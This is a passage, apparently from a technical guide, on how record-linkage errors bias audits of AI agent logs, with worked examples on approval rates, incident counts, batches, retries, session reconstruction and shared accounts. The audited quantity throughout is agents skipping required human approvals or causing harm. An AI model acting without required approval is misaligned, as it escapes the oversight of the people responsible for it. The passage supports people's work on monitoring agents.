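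The linkage's recall and precision can't be used to get a and b, because they measure different things. *Assessing data linkage quality in cohort studies* warns about this for death registers, where the share of deaths that the linkage detects is not the share of true matches that it finds. Suppose the linkage above misses 4,950 of the 99,000 matches, for a recall of 95%. In 1,980 of those cases, the call links to some other call's approval, so the auditor still counts it as approved. Only the other 2,970 calls, which have no link, count toward a. Precision is 97.8%, since 94,050 of the 96,130 links are correct, but b is 10%.

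### When a link signals an incident

Linkage errors have the opposite effect on incident rates, because a link now indicates harm. Suppose 50 of the 100,000 calls led to harm. The company's register of harm reports also covers its human staff, so many of its reports belong to no agent call. The auditor misses the link for 20% of the real incidents and falsely links 0.1% of the harmless calls to a report.

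The audit finds 40 of the 50 real incidents. It also counts about 100 harmless calls as incidents (0.1% of 99,950). It therefore reports about 140 incidents, a rate of 0.14% instead of 0.05%.

Moore, Amin and colleagues (2014), in *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies Affects Estimation*, give the general formula:

observed events = true events × sensitivity + non-events × (1 − specificity)

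Sensitivity is the share of true events that the linkage detects, and specificity is the share of non-events that it does not mistake for events. Specificity matters much more when events are rare, because missed links can only affect the few events that happened, while false links can affect everything else. Among 100,000 calls with 50 true events, missing 20% of the events loses 10, while mistaking 0.1% of the other 99,950 calls for events adds about 100.

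| Missed incidents | Harmless calls falsely linked | Incidents counted | Of these, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 140 | 40 |
| 0% | 0.1% | 150 | 50 |
| 20% | 0.01% | 50 | 40 |
| 20% | 0% | 40 | 40 |

Finding every real incident raises the total from 140 to 150, which is further from the true count. Cutting the false links by a factor of ten lowers it to 50.

Linkage always underestimates the true rate if specificity is perfect. Moore and colleagues also write that high specificity is enough, but in this example specificity is 99.9% and the audit still counts almost three times too many incidents.

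In their own study, they linked 85,203 people who had been in prison in New South Wales to Australia's national death index and found 5,137 deaths. They checked the linkage against prisoners whose fate was known from prison records. Of 311 who had died in prison, the linkage found 275, a sensitivity of 88.4%. Of 7,558 who were alive in prison at the end of the study, it wrongly linked 23 to a death, a specificity of 99.7%. About 6% of the whole group had died, so missed deaths outnumbered false ones and the count was too low. With the same error rates, the count would have been too high if fewer than about 2.6% had died.

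Moore and colleagues recommend repeating any such analysis with exact matches only, because exact rules make almost no false links. This is good advice for incidents, but for approvals it leads the auditor to wrongly flag more approved calls, because the auditor flags calls that have no link and a strict rule leaves more calls unlinked. The strictest rule in the earlier scoring example missed 18.8% of the matches. If an approval linkage missed the same share and left those calls unlinked, the auditor would wrongly flag about 18,600 approved calls.

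An auditor who needs both figures should therefore consider linking with two thresholds, a strict one for harm reports and a looser one for approvals. Suppose the looser threshold lowers a to 0.5% but raises b to 40%. The audit then reports a rate of 1.1%, which is close to the true rate, but it finds only 600 of the 1,000 unapproved calls, compared with 900 under the stricter threshold. Someone investigating violations might well prefer the stricter threshold, even though its rate is less accurate.

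### Working back to the true rate

If the auditor knows a and b, the formula can run backwards. Collecting the terms in π gives r = a + π(1 − a − b), and so

π = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

For the invented deployment, this gives (0.0387 − 0.03) / 0.87 = 0.01, the true rate of 1%. Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and use it to correct the results of imperfect screening tests. AI researchers now use it when one language model grades another's output, as in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

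Moore and colleagues derived an equivalent formula for linked data. Applying it raised their death count from 5,137 to 5,540, and the prisoners' mortality from 3.9 to 4.2 times that expected in the general population. They still recommend presenting the uncorrected result as the main finding, because their method does not account for uncertainty in the error rates. This recommendation is easier to accept for a correction of 8%, like theirs, than for a fourfold one.

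The correction is only as good as its inputs, above all a. None of the studies of agent logs described so far measured a or b for approvals, so an auditor would have to estimate them. This is what happens to an observed rate of 3.87% under different assumptions:

| Assumed a | Assumed b | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | 1.00% |
| 2% | 10% | 2.1% |
| 3.5% | 10% | 0.43% |
| 4% | 10% | −0.15% |
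| 3% | 0% | 0.90% |
| 3% | 50% | 1.85% |

If the auditor's value for a is one percentage point too low, the corrected rate doubles, and if it is one point too high, the corrected rate is negative. The value of b matters far less at this true rate, because raising it from 0% to 50% only doubles the corrected rate.

A negative rate is impossible, and Moore and colleagues call such results "nonsense". The estimate is negative whenever the assumed a is larger than the observed rate. The usual cause is a wrong a. For example, an auditor might take the linkage's recall of 95% to mean that a is 5%, which gives an estimate of −1.3%. A small audit can also produce a negative estimate by chance. With 1,000 calls, ten of them unapproved, and a and b exactly right, the estimate falls below zero about 4% of the time. In either case, rounding the estimate up to zero and reporting no violations would be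 a mistake.

Error rates that vary from call to call cause a less visible problem. The formula remains correct if a is the average over all approved calls and b the average over all unapproved ones. The trouble is that auditors tend to measure error rates on whichever records are easiest to check. Suppose 90% of the approved calls have complete arguments in the log and an a of 1%, while the other 10% have their arguments blanked out and an a of 21%. The average is 3%. An auditor who checks only the complete records will use 1% and "correct" the rate to 3.2%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* makes the same objection to convenient validation samples and recommends drawing the sample by the same random design as the audit itself. (When error rates differ between the groups being compared, the comparison is distorted as well.)

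The error rates must also use the same unit as the observed rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language models that check the conversations of transaction agents, estimated that if the checker reports defects in 10% of cases, the true rate is 29% to 56%. The paper presents this range as a rough illustration because the checker's recall of about 20% was measured on types of defect, while the observed rate counted conversation turns. Similarly, a missed-link rate per session would be unsuitable for correcting a rate per call.

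The formula fails when 1 − a − b is zero, because the auditor is then as likely to flag an approved call as an unapproved one, and the flags carry no information. This is a realistic risk with human approvals. In the earlier example, with one similar call a minute and a ten-minute window, almost every unapproved call had an approval for some other call close by. An auditor who accepts any approval in the window will have b near 100%, a near 0% and an observed rate near zero, whatever the agents did. *Catching One in Five* similarly concludes that, without independent data, a checker's report of zero defects sets no limit on the true rate.

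*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this value is close to zero. Auditor B, who gave every unapproved call another call's approval, had b = 100% and a = 1.01%. With the exact values, the formula returns the true rate of 1%, but it would return 9.9% if B estimated a as 1.11%.

An auditor who knows only that one of the errors is negligible can still bound the true rate. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that a model classified 73% of nearly a million tool calls as involving a person. In manual checks, the model's labels of no human involvement were almost always right, but it sometimes labeled calls as involving a person when none was involved. The same arithmetic applies to these classification errors as to linkage errors. With a near zero, r = π(1 − b), so the true share of calls without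 a person was probably at least 27%.

### When there should be no approval record

Every call in the example so far needed an approval, but real coding agents can often act without one. According to *Agent approvals & security*, OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex, the "Auto" preset lets the agent edit files and run commands in its working directory without asking. It must ask before editing files elsewhere or running commands that need the network. Users at OpenAI itself can also approve a type of action for a whole session (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic found that newer Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%.

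Such calls never had individual approval records, so the correct number of links to individual approvals is zero, however good the matching is.

Shaw, Harron and colleagues (2022), in *Biases arising from linked administrative data for epidemiological research*, describe linking a cohort of social assistance applicants in Brazil to the national death register. The linkage rate averaged 17.3%, but we can't tell from this rate how many links were missed, because neither file covers the whole population. Similarly, an auditor can't tell how many links were missed from the share of calls that link to an approval, unless the auditor knows which calls required one.

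Suppose the company's agents make another 25,000 state-changing calls under a standing rule that lets them proceed without asking, bringing the total to 125,000. Even if every link were correct, 26,000 calls would have no approval, because these 25,000 didn't need one and another 1,000 went ahead without the approval they should have had.

| What the auditor does with the 26,000 unlinked calls | Reported rate |
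|---|---|
| Counts them all as unapproved | 26,000 / 125,000 = 20.8% |
| Sets aside the 25,000 that needed no approval | 1,000 / 100,000 = 1.0% |
| Treats them all as failed joins and drops them | 0 / 99,000 = 0% |

In the first two rows, 20.8% of the calls had no individual human approval, and agents skipped a required approval 1% of the time. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and it is a mistake to report the first as if it were the second. The third row is wrong on any reading because the auditor excluded every violation along with the exempt calls.

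The correction can introduce the same error. If the auditor assumes that every call should link and uses the share of unlinked calls as the estimate of a, then a equals r, and the corrected rate is zero no matter how many approvals the agents skipped.

Exempt calls can also cause missed links if they are matched to approvals that belong to other calls. If 10% of the 25,000 exempt calls link to an approval and each approval can have only one link, up to 2,500 approved calls will not be linked to their approvals. This could add up to 2.5 percentage points to a, so the auditor should remove exempt calls before linking.

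To do so, the auditor needs to know which calls were exempt, but the logs may not show this. Claude Code gives the same label, "config", to calls allowed by a standing rule and to calls allowed by a permission from earlier in the session, and according to Anthropic's documentation, the event does not show which one applied. Interactive sessions also mark later calls under a session-long grant as automatic, while non-interactive sessions record them as the user's own decisions. Two teams with identical habits could therefore get very different rates of human approval. In Codex, a company can send approval requests to a reviewing agent, so an auditor may link an approval to the right call and still be wrong to count it as human.

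Like approvals, records of requests that bypass the gateway can be absent by design, and so can records of the undone actions that left no row in Theodoro's end states. An auditor who dropped those undone actions as failed joins would lose a sample that matters in a search for mistakes. A missing approval also doesn't prove that nobody checked. Anthropic points out that an agent that seems to act alone in the company's API traffic may have a person reviewing its work at a later stage that the company can't see.

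### A correct total with the wrong calls in it

The two errors push the rate in opposite directions, so they can cancel. In the invented deployment with b = 10%, false links hide 100 of the unapproved calls. If a is about 0.1%, the auditor also wrongly flags about 100 approved calls. The audit then reports the correct total of 1,000 unapproved calls, but about 100 of them had an approval. The errors also cancel in the incident count when the false-link rate is 0.01%. The total is the correct 50, but it includes ten harmless calls and omits ten real incidents. Auditor B's list was the extreme case, because its total was right but it contained no genuine violations.

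In *The Effect of Record Linkage Errors on Statistical Inference*, Krewski, Wang and colleagues (2001) studied this cancellation in cohorts linked to death records and concluded that the bias disappears when the false positive rate equals the false negative rate. Their derivation multiplies both rates by the size of the whole cohort, so equal rates mean equal numbers of errors. But with a and b as defined here, equal rates do not cancel when violations are rare. If both are 5%, a true violation rate of 1% is measured as 5.9%.

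They also show that errors that cancel on average still add random variation. Even if exactly 1,000 calls lacked approval every month, the number flagged would vary around 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 14, assuming a is 0.1%, b is 10%, and errors are independent across calls.

The correction formula adjusts the total but does not correct the list. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), which scanned AI agents' add-on packages for security flaws, provides a real example, though its errors come from a classifier rather than linkage. The scanner flagged 26.1% of the packages, and the formula raised this only to 26.5%. But in a validation sample, the scanner had missed 11 of 63 vulnerable packages and flagged 8 of 137 harmless ones. At those error rates, about one in six of the packages it flagged was harmless, and it missed about one in six of the vulnerable ones.

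## When one record belongs with many: batches, retries, sessions and shared accounts

The formula for the unapproved-action rate assumes that a call has one approval or none, but agents often break that assumption. One call can refund 20 orders, a slow connection can make an agent send the same refund twice, and several agents can share one account. An auditor who finds several possible matches for a record has to work out why there are several, because the right number of links could be 20, two or one.

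### Batches, retries and ambiguous candidates

If an auditor finds three payment records close to one refund call, all three links may be right, because the call may have requested three refunds. This is one-to-many linkage, where one record can correctly match several in the other file. Delegated work has the same structure. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that an agent makes about 11 tool calls on average to complete one user request. If a company's policy lets a person approve the request as a whole, one approval covers all 11 calls. A one-to-one rule would link the approval to one call and flag the other ten as unapproved.

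The three payment records may instead be repeated records of one refund. Logging software can deliver the same entry twice, and an agent that gets no answer can send its request again. *SMetric* (Wang, Lin et al., 2026) notes that an agent treats a request as failed if the response takes too long. Or the three payments may belong to three different calls, so only one is the true match and the auditor doesn't know which.

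The contents of the records often show why one record matches several others. Three different order numbers point to a batch. Copies with the same record number point to duplicate delivery, and the same order under two request numbers, with a timeout in between, points to a retry. If the logs omit these fields, all three situations look the same.

Retries need particular care because a repeated request can have a repeated effect. Suppose people approve 1,000 refunds, the agents resend 50 of the requests after a timeout, and the payment service pays ten of those 50 refunds twice. The logs will show 1,050 requests and 1,010 payments. An auditor who merges repeats into one record will count 1,000 payments and miss the ten double payments, which are the only harm in this example. If the auditor instead links each approval to only one request, the audit will flag the 50 repeated requests (4.8%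 of the total) as unapproved, although a person approved every refund.

Agents also repeat themselves when nothing has failed. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) studied 14.44 million search requests that outside agents sent to a research search engine between June and December 2025. In a sample of sessions with two to ten queries, 32% of the steps from one query to the next were near-duplicates, with a median gap of six seconds. In fact-seeking sessions, the share was almost 43% by the ninth step. The logs couldn't show whether the agents were stuck or double-checking. An auditor who removed similar calls made close together would delete many real actions, and long sessions would probably lose the most.

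### How a join multiplies rows

A database join returns one row for every pair of records that meets its condition. If a batch call matches two gateway records and 20 payments, joining all three logs gives 2 × 20 = 40 rows. If each payment is $10, the call moved $200. Adding up the payment column gives $400, because every payment appears twice. Adding up the amount in the call record gives $8,000, because the $200 appears 40 times.

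Rates change too, because each call counts once for every record it matches. Suppose agents make 900 calls with one effect each and 100 batch calls with 20 effects each, and ten of these 1,000 calls had no approval. Joining the calls to their effects gives 2,900 rows. If the ten are single calls, 0.3% of the rows lack an approval, and if they are batch calls, 6.9% do. Each figure is correct as a share of effects, but the share of calls without approval is 1% in both cases. An ordinary join also drops calls with no effect record, so they don't count at all.

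The auditor can prevent this by reducing each log to one row per call before joining, with columns for the number of effects and whether any was harmful. Counting distinct call identifiers also works. Deleting rows that look identical is riskier, because two $10 refunds to the same customer in the same second may both be real.

### Four rules for choosing links

When a record has several candidate matches, the auditor can force a one-to-one linkage, take the best match, keep all the matches and weight them, or discard the record as ambiguous.

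| Rule | When it is right | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Force one-to-one | Each record has at most one partner, as with single-use approvals | A batch keeps one effect, and a retry loses its approval |
| Take the best candidate | One candidate is nearly always far ahead | Close calls all go the same way |
| Keep all candidates with weights | The weights are accurate probabilities and the figure is a total or an average | Weights that assume one partner shrink a batch |
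| Discard ambiguous records | Ambiguity is unrelated to harm | Busy periods, batches and retries drop out |

Kamat and colleagues write the one-to-one rule as two constraints. Let C_ij be 1 if the auditor links call i to effect j, and 0 otherwise. Then

Σ_i C_ij ≤ 1 for every effect j

Σ_j C_ij ≤ 1 for every call i

The first constraint allows each effect at most one call, and the second allows each call at most one effect. For a batch, the auditor should keep the first and drop the second, so that twenty effects can share one call. Where the one-to-one rule does apply, links that break it are useful evidence of error.

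Without the second constraint, it also matters whether we choose the best call for each effect or the best effect for each call. For a batch call with 20 effects, the first method can recover all 20, while the second keeps only one.

Even when records are matched in the right direction, taking the best candidate can bias a total. Suppose 1,000 harmful payments each have two candidates, an agent's call with a probability of 70% and a request by human staff with a probability of 30%. The auditor would attribute all 1,000 payments to agents, but only about 700 came from agents. Adding up the agent probabilities instead gives 700. This works only if the probabilities are accurate. The scores in the earlier matching example were not accurate for retries, because both attempts had odds of 813 to 1.

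Weights are also unsuitable for counting sessions with at least one incident. Suppose two harmful effects could each have come from session X or session Y, with equal probability. The weights add up to one incident per session, which suggests that both sessions had one. But if the two effects are independent, they came from the same session half the time, so the expected number of affected sessions is 1.5. If they came from one batch, the number is exactly 1. Kamat and colleagues describe a method that avoids this problem. The analyst draws a complete set of links at random according to its probability, computes the figure, and repeats this many times. Each draw obeys the constraints, and the spread of the results shows how much the figure depends on uncertain links.

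When an event has several records, the auditor usually wants to reduce them to one. Kaplan, Betancourt and Steorts (2018), in *Posterior Prototyping*, compare four ways to do this. The analyst can pick a record at random, pick the most central one, or build a composite from averages and majority votes. The analyst can also find the most central record under each of many sampled linkages and weight each record by how often it is chosen, which carries linkage uncertainty into the final estimate. These methods are suited to duplicates rather than batches. Even for retries, a composite can describe something that never happened. If two attempts at a refund failed and the third succeeded, a majority vote on the status field gives "failed", even though the refund went through.

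Discarding ambiguous records can bias an audit because ambiguity is rarely random. Similar calls occur close together when the system is busy or an agent keeps retrying, and an agent may well do more damage at those times than during normal operation.

### The same batches under each rule

The 900 single calls and 100 batch calls above show how large the bias can be. Suppose 9 of the 900 single-call effects (1%) and 100 of the 2,000 batch effects (5%) were harmful, for a total of 109 out of 2,900.

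| What the auditor does | Effects counted | Harmful effects | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links every effect to its call | 2,900 | 109 | 3.8% |
| Keeps one random effect per call | 1,000 | about 14 | 1.4% |
| Gives the effects of each call weights that add up to one | 1,000 | 14 | 1.4% |
| Discards calls with several candidates | 900 | 9 | 1.0% |

If the auditor keeps one random effect per call, all nine harmful single effects remain, but only about five of the 100 harmful batch effects do. The third row gives the same rate because making the weights add up to one treats the 20 effects as 20 guesses about a single partner. Keeping the best-scoring effect for each call would also give about 1.4% if the score is unrelated to harm. If batches go wrong only toward the end, keeping the earliest effect would do worse, finding 9 harmful effects in 1,000, or 0.9%.

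An auditor who has only one random effect per call can still correct the rate by counting each batch effect 20 times. This gives (9 + 5 × 20) / 2,900, or 3.8% on average. The estimate is noisy because it rests on about five harmful batch records. If every batch contained one harmful effect, the standard deviation would be about 1.5 percentage points. The correction also requires the size of each batch, which the auditor has to estimate if no log itemizes the batch.

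The totals above don't determine the share of calls that led to harm. If each batch call had exactly one harmful effect, 109 of the 1,000 calls led to harm, or 10.9%. If each batch effect was independently likely to be harmful, about 64 batch calls would include at least one harmful effect, and the rate would be about 7.3%. If all 100 harmful batch effects came from five batches that went completely wrong, the rate would be 1.4%. In the last case, the agent might have applied a single bad instruction to whole batches, and an auditor who sees only the total can't distinguish that from a hundred separate mistakes.

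### Sessions that linkage splits or merges

A log of tool calls has one entry per call, not one per session, so the auditor has to group the calls into sessions before counting them. Errors in the grouping, which Doidge and Harron call splitting and merging, change the number of sessions. In their example, two hospital admissions count as one person admitted twice if the records are linked, and as two people admitted once each if they aren't. They warn of this risk whenever linkage has to establish the unit of analysis. Splitting also affects figures about order, such as the share of sessions whose first action was harmful, because a split session has two first actions.

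Suppose 5% of 1,000 sessions contain one incident each.

| Grouping | Sessions counted | Sessions with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Every session split in half | 2,000 | 50 | 2.5% |
| Random pairs of sessions merged | 500 | about 49 | 9.75% |

Splitting doubles the number of sessions, but each incident still falls in only one half. After merging, a session is free of incidents only if both of its parts were, which has a probability of 0.95² = 90.25%. If the auditor merges k random sessions and a share p of the originals had an incident, the rate becomes

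1 − (1 − p)^k

The incident rate per call is the same in all three rows, so it gives no warning that the session rate has moved.

The effect of splitting sessions depends on how incidents cluster. If each of the 50 harmful sessions had two incidents at random points, there would be a 50% chance that both fell in the same half. On average, 75 of the 2,000 half-sessions would contain at least one incident, a rate of 3.75%.

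Some harm comes only from a sequence of actions. An agent may be allowed to read customer records and also to send email outside the company, but not to do the first and then the second. If a session is cut at one random point and the two steps also fall at random points, the cut separates them one time in three, because each of the three points is equally likely to be the middle one. With three random cuts, the two steps stay together only 40% of the time. Steps that occur close together are less likely to be separated by a random cut.

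Merging sessions can also create sequences of actions that no agent carried out. Suppose 10% of sessions only read customer records, another 10% only send outside email, and none does both. If the auditor merges random pairs, 2% of the merged sessions will contain both actions, and the reading will come first in about half of these. Among 500 merged sessions, about five will therefore look like data leaks.

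### Rebuilding sessions from request logs

Two large studies had to rebuild agent sessions because the requests carried no session identifier. Both used a better method than dividing requests at pauses, but neither measured how often its method wrongly split or merged sessions.

The search requests that Ning and colleagues studied came from only 558 internet addresses. Analysts of human searches usually treat a 30-minute pause as the end of a session, but agents often send several queries at once, so closeness in time doesn't show that two queries belong together. Ning and colleagues had a language model label about 200,000 pairs of queries as the same research task or different ones, then trained a smaller classifier on these labels. They assigned each query to the open session from the same address that the classifier scored highest, or to a new session if no score reached 0.5. They also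 started a new session after any ten-minute pause. This produced 3.97 million sessions, about 7,100 per address.

The classifier agreed with the language model's labels on 94.2% of the pairs kept out of training, but this doesn't measure agreement with the true sessions. If each of the nine steps in a ten-query session had an independent 5.8% chance of an error, only 58% of such sessions would be free of errors. The researchers inspected 100 random sessions, set aside four unusually long ones and found that each of the others had a single objective. This check can detect merging, but it can hardly detect splitting, because part of a session with a single objective also has a single objective. Nearly 48% of the sessions consisted of a single query, and the check can't show how many of these were fragments.

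Wang and colleagues had stronger evidence, from two hours of requests that a commercial coding agent made to two computing clusters of a large model provider. A model keeps no memory between requests, so the agent resends the whole conversation each time. The researchers linked two requests if they came from the same user, the second had a turn number one higher, and its prompt began with the prompt of the first. They compared prompts using scrambled codes for blocks of 512 tokens, so they didn't need the text itself.

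Wang and colleagues' rule fails when an agent shortens its context. Coding agents do this by replacing a long conversation with a summary, so the next prompt no longer begins with the previous one. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) reports that in a research product, 90.9% of sessions with several calls had at least one call with less context than the call before it. The rule couldn't link such a call to its predecessor, because a shorter prompt can't begin with a longer one.

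The session lengths also suggest that some sessions were split. The rebuilt sessions averaged 2.3 requests, compared with 33 in a public set of coding-agent runs that Wang and colleagues used as a check. The averages in *TraceLab* imply more than 70 steps per session. Part of the gap must have other causes, since the two-hour window cut off long sessions and the public runs were all benchmark tasks. Wang and colleagues used the sessions to study how to spread requests across machines, where splitting a session reduces speed somewhat. In an audit, the same split would lower the incident rate per session and make the agent look safer.

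### Anthropic's study of single tool calls

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy examined individual tool calls instead of rebuilding sessions. Other companies' software reaches Anthropic's models through its public API, and Anthropic had no reliable way to group these requests into sessions. The researchers drew 998,481 tool calls at random and had a model classify each one separately. The model could read the instructions and the conversation up to that call, but the researchers couldn't connect one sampled call with another from the same run.

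Apart from the model's classification errors, this design gives sound estimates of shares of tool calls. Software engineering made up nearly 50% of the calls. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A company needs figures like these to know how much of its agents' activity a given control would affect.

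These figures do not give shares of sessions, deployments or agents. Anthropic lists as a limitation that the sample over-represents deployments that make many calls in sequence, and session lengths vary enough for this to matter. In *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, the median session made 3 model calls in a chat product and 13 in the research product, where the longest 1% made 160 or more. *Talaria* (2026) reports a median of 11 model calls per run and a maximum of 187 across 445 runs on software tasks. If tool calls vary similarly, a random call is far more likely to come from a given very long session than from a given typical one.

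Suppose 100 coding sessions make 50 tool calls each and 1,000 customer-service sessions make five each. Coding then makes up 50% of the calls but only 9% of the sessions. The Decoder's headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, draws the stronger conclusion, and Anthropic's own text says at one point that agents are "concentrated in a single industry". A share of tool calls can't establish that, though it may be true.

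The share of irreversible actions has the same problem. If every session had 13 tool calls and 0.8% of all calls were irreversible, anywhere from 0.8% to 10.4% of sessions could contain an irreversible action, depending on how those actions cluster.

Counting by call instead of by task may also have made human involvement look less common. The model classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks as involving a person, compared with 67% of calls on highly complex ones. If complex tasks take more calls, they count for more in the overall figure of 73%, and the share of tasks involving a person would be higher.

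Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product, so it could measure how long the agent worked between stops, how often users interrupted it, and how users' habits changed with experience. For example, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025. But Claude Code is one product, used overwhelmingly for software, so these findings can't replace the missing session data for other agents.

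The limitation still appears to hold for ordinary API traffic. A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, but these are also Claude Code sessions. Anthropic's *enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which three outside institutions ran their own studies of Claude usage data in the spring of 2026, but wider access doesn't by itself supply a missing session identifier. The situation has changed for customers who let Anthropic host their agents. Apache Airflow's *Source code for airflow.providers.anthropic.hooks.anthropic*, part of a tool for scheduling data jobs, includes a session object for Anthropic's Managed Agents service, so an auditor of such an agent should not have to rebuild the session. For other API customers, Anthropic could try to match prompts as Wang and colleagues did, but it would have to measure the matching errors before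 reporting any per-session results.

### Accounts that merge agents and people

Shared credentials hide who was behind an action, so they cause different actors' records to be merged even when every link is technically right. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes this gap in current logs, as does *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a report for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity.

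Suppose an agent makes 600 changes under a developer's account, six of them without a required approval, and the developer makes another 200 by hand, which need no approval. The agent's unapproved-action rate is 1%, but the rate for the whole account is 206 out of 800, or about 26%. Incident rates computed for the account also mix the agent's actions with the developer's.

When several agents share one service account, their records are combined, as they are when sessions are merged. If each of 20 agents independently has a 5% chance of an incident in a given week, the account has a 64% chance of at least one. The total number of incidents is still correct, but the auditor can't tell whether one agent caused them all or each agent caused a few. A company would replace the agent in the first case and look for a common cause in the second.

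Other identifiers can be just as broad. A user in the data of Wang and colleagues could be one person or a whole organization, and each internet address in the search logs averaged thousands of sessions. An agent's account can also represent a whole team. South notes that there is no widely used protocol for agents that several people share in a chat channel or code repository.

Credentials can also make one agent look like several. Some systems issue short-lived credentials and replace them automatically. If an agent's credential is replaced every hour, an auditor who counts credentials would count 24 agents a day. In the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, software has been able to register itself and receive a new client ID without any link to an accountable developer. South considers such an ID too weak to identify an agent.

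A credential that names both the user and the agent would prevent much of this, but it can't repair old logs. Outsiders who encounter an agent have another option while it is still active. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron and Gressel, 2026) describes a method in which an authorized party plants distinctive signals in content the agent will read, then asks the model's vendor to search its session logs for them within a narrow time window. The paper reports that this reliably identifies the session and the account responsible for it, and that matching exact words is enough if the operator isn't trying to evade detection. The method depends on the vendor's cooperation, and several agents may share the account it identifies.

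### What counts as the same agent

To count incidents per agent, an auditor has to decide when two records concern the same agent. The answer could depend on the model, the instructions, the deployment, the credential or the person the agent works for. Suppose a company runs ten agents and edits each one's instructions every week, and five of them have one incident each during the year. If each deployment counts as one agent, 50% of the agents had an incident. If each new version of the instructions counts as a new agent, there were 520 agents, and about 1% had one. Both figures can be useful, but a reader can't interpret either without knowing how the auditor defined an agent.

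The logging system may also apply a definition of sameness that nobody chose. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) distinguishes the rule of sameness that a record system declares from the one its software applies. Suppose a company declares that an agent remains the same when someone corrects a typo in its instructions, but the software assigns a new agent number after every edit. Each record is accurate and none contradicts another, so an ordinary consistency check finds nothing wrong. Case's audit looks for pairs of records that the declared rule treats as the same and the software treats as different.

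This test detects splitting but by design does not count merging as a failure. A log that attributes the work of 20 agents to one service account would pass, because it never separates records that belong together. An agent audit therefore also needs the reverse comparison, for records that the declaration assigns to different agents but the log assigns to the same one.

A system that passes can fail later even if its records and software don't change. Suppose agents 7 and 12 looked like separate deployments, and the company then finds a migration record showing that agent 12 is agent 7 under a new name. Under the declared rule they are now one agent with two numbers, so the auditor has to recompute every per-agent figure.

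## Comparing models and safeguards with imperfectly linked records

Companies often audit agents to learn whether a new model skips approvals more often than the old one, or whether a safeguard prevents harm. Linkage errors can distort these comparisons even when both groups' records go through the same linkage process. Equal errors don't create a difference between two groups that behave alike, but they shrink a real one. Unequal errors can create a difference where none exists or reverse a real one.

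### Random false links shrink a difference

Suppose half of an agent's calls go to a reviewer before they run and half don't. The true harm rate is 4% without a reviewer and 1% with one. The trace shows which calls had a reviewer, a separate log shows whether each call did harm, and the auditor has to link the two. If 20% of the links go to a random record, those calls get the harm value of a random call, which is harmful 2.5% of the time. The audit therefore finds these rates:

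without a reviewer: 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 2.5% = 3.7%

with a reviewer: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 2.5% = 1.3%

The ratio between the groups' harm rates falls from 4 to about 2.8, and the difference falls by 20%, from 3 percentage points to 2.4. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. The overall harm rate is still 2.5%, so checking it would not reveal the linkage errors.

About 1% of all calls have the wrong harm value, but because harm is rare, 38% of the reviewed calls that the audit counts as harmful did no harm.

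The smaller group's measured rate usually changes more. If only 10% of calls had a reviewer, 3.7% of all calls would be harmful, and the audit would find harm in 3.94% of calls without a reviewer and 1.54% of calls with one. The difference is again 2.4 points, but nearly all of the error is now in the reviewed group.

These effects depend on where the false links go. If they always went to another call in the same group, they wouldn't change either group's rate on average. If they always went to a call in the other group, the measured rates would be 3.4% and 1.6%, and the difference would shrink by 40% instead of 20%. This could happen in an experiment that sends every second call to a reviewer, because a link that is off by one record always points to a call in the wrong group. If more than half of the links were off by one, the reviewer would appear to cause harm.

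### The same effect in a regression

An auditor might also want to know how one quantity changes with another, for example how the cost of an agent's mistakes rises with the length of its sessions. Suppose the true relationship is a straight line,

y = β₀ + β₁x + noise

where x is the session's length, from one log, and y is the cost, from another. If a link is correct with probability λ and otherwise goes to a random session, the expected cost in the linked file is

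λ(β₀ + β₁x) + (1 − λ) × average cost

The slope is now λβ₁, so 20% false links make the line 20% flatter. The intercept moves in the opposite direction to compensate.

This result assumes exchangeable linkage error, meaning that every record is equally likely to be linked correctly and a false link is equally likely to go to any other record. A weaker version requires this only within blocks, such as all refunds made in the same hour. Agent logs probably violate even the weaker version, because a call is much more likely to be falsely linked to a retry or a parallel call than to a random call from the same hour.

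Di Consiglio and Tuoto (2018), in *When adjusting for the bias due to linkage errors*, tested the effect with real linkage software on fictitious personal records that contained typos and missing values. When they linked on date of birth alone, 1.9% of the links were false and the software missed 14.9% of the matches. The estimated slope was 4.87, which is 2.2% lower than the 4.98 found under perfect linkage. This drop was close to the share of false links, although the errors were not exchangeable.

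They found almost no effect in a logistic regression, which models a yes-or-no outcome, and suggested this was because two records often share the same value by chance. This is weak reassurance for auditors, because the reported coefficient of about −1.57 is what these data give for a model without an intercept. In such a model, a single coefficient has to represent both the overall rate and the difference between the groups. Random false links don't change the overall rate, so that coefficient hardly changes. In the reviewer example, by contrast, the odds ratio, the usual result of a logistic regression, would fall from 4.1 to 2.9.

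### Unequal errors create a difference

Suppose two models behave identically. Each makes 100,000 calls and has a true unapproved-action rate of 1%. For both models, the auditor falsely links 10% of the unapproved calls to some other call's approval, but fails to link 1% of the first model's approved calls and 3% of the second's. The formula for the observed rate then gives 1.89% for the first model and 3.87% for the second.

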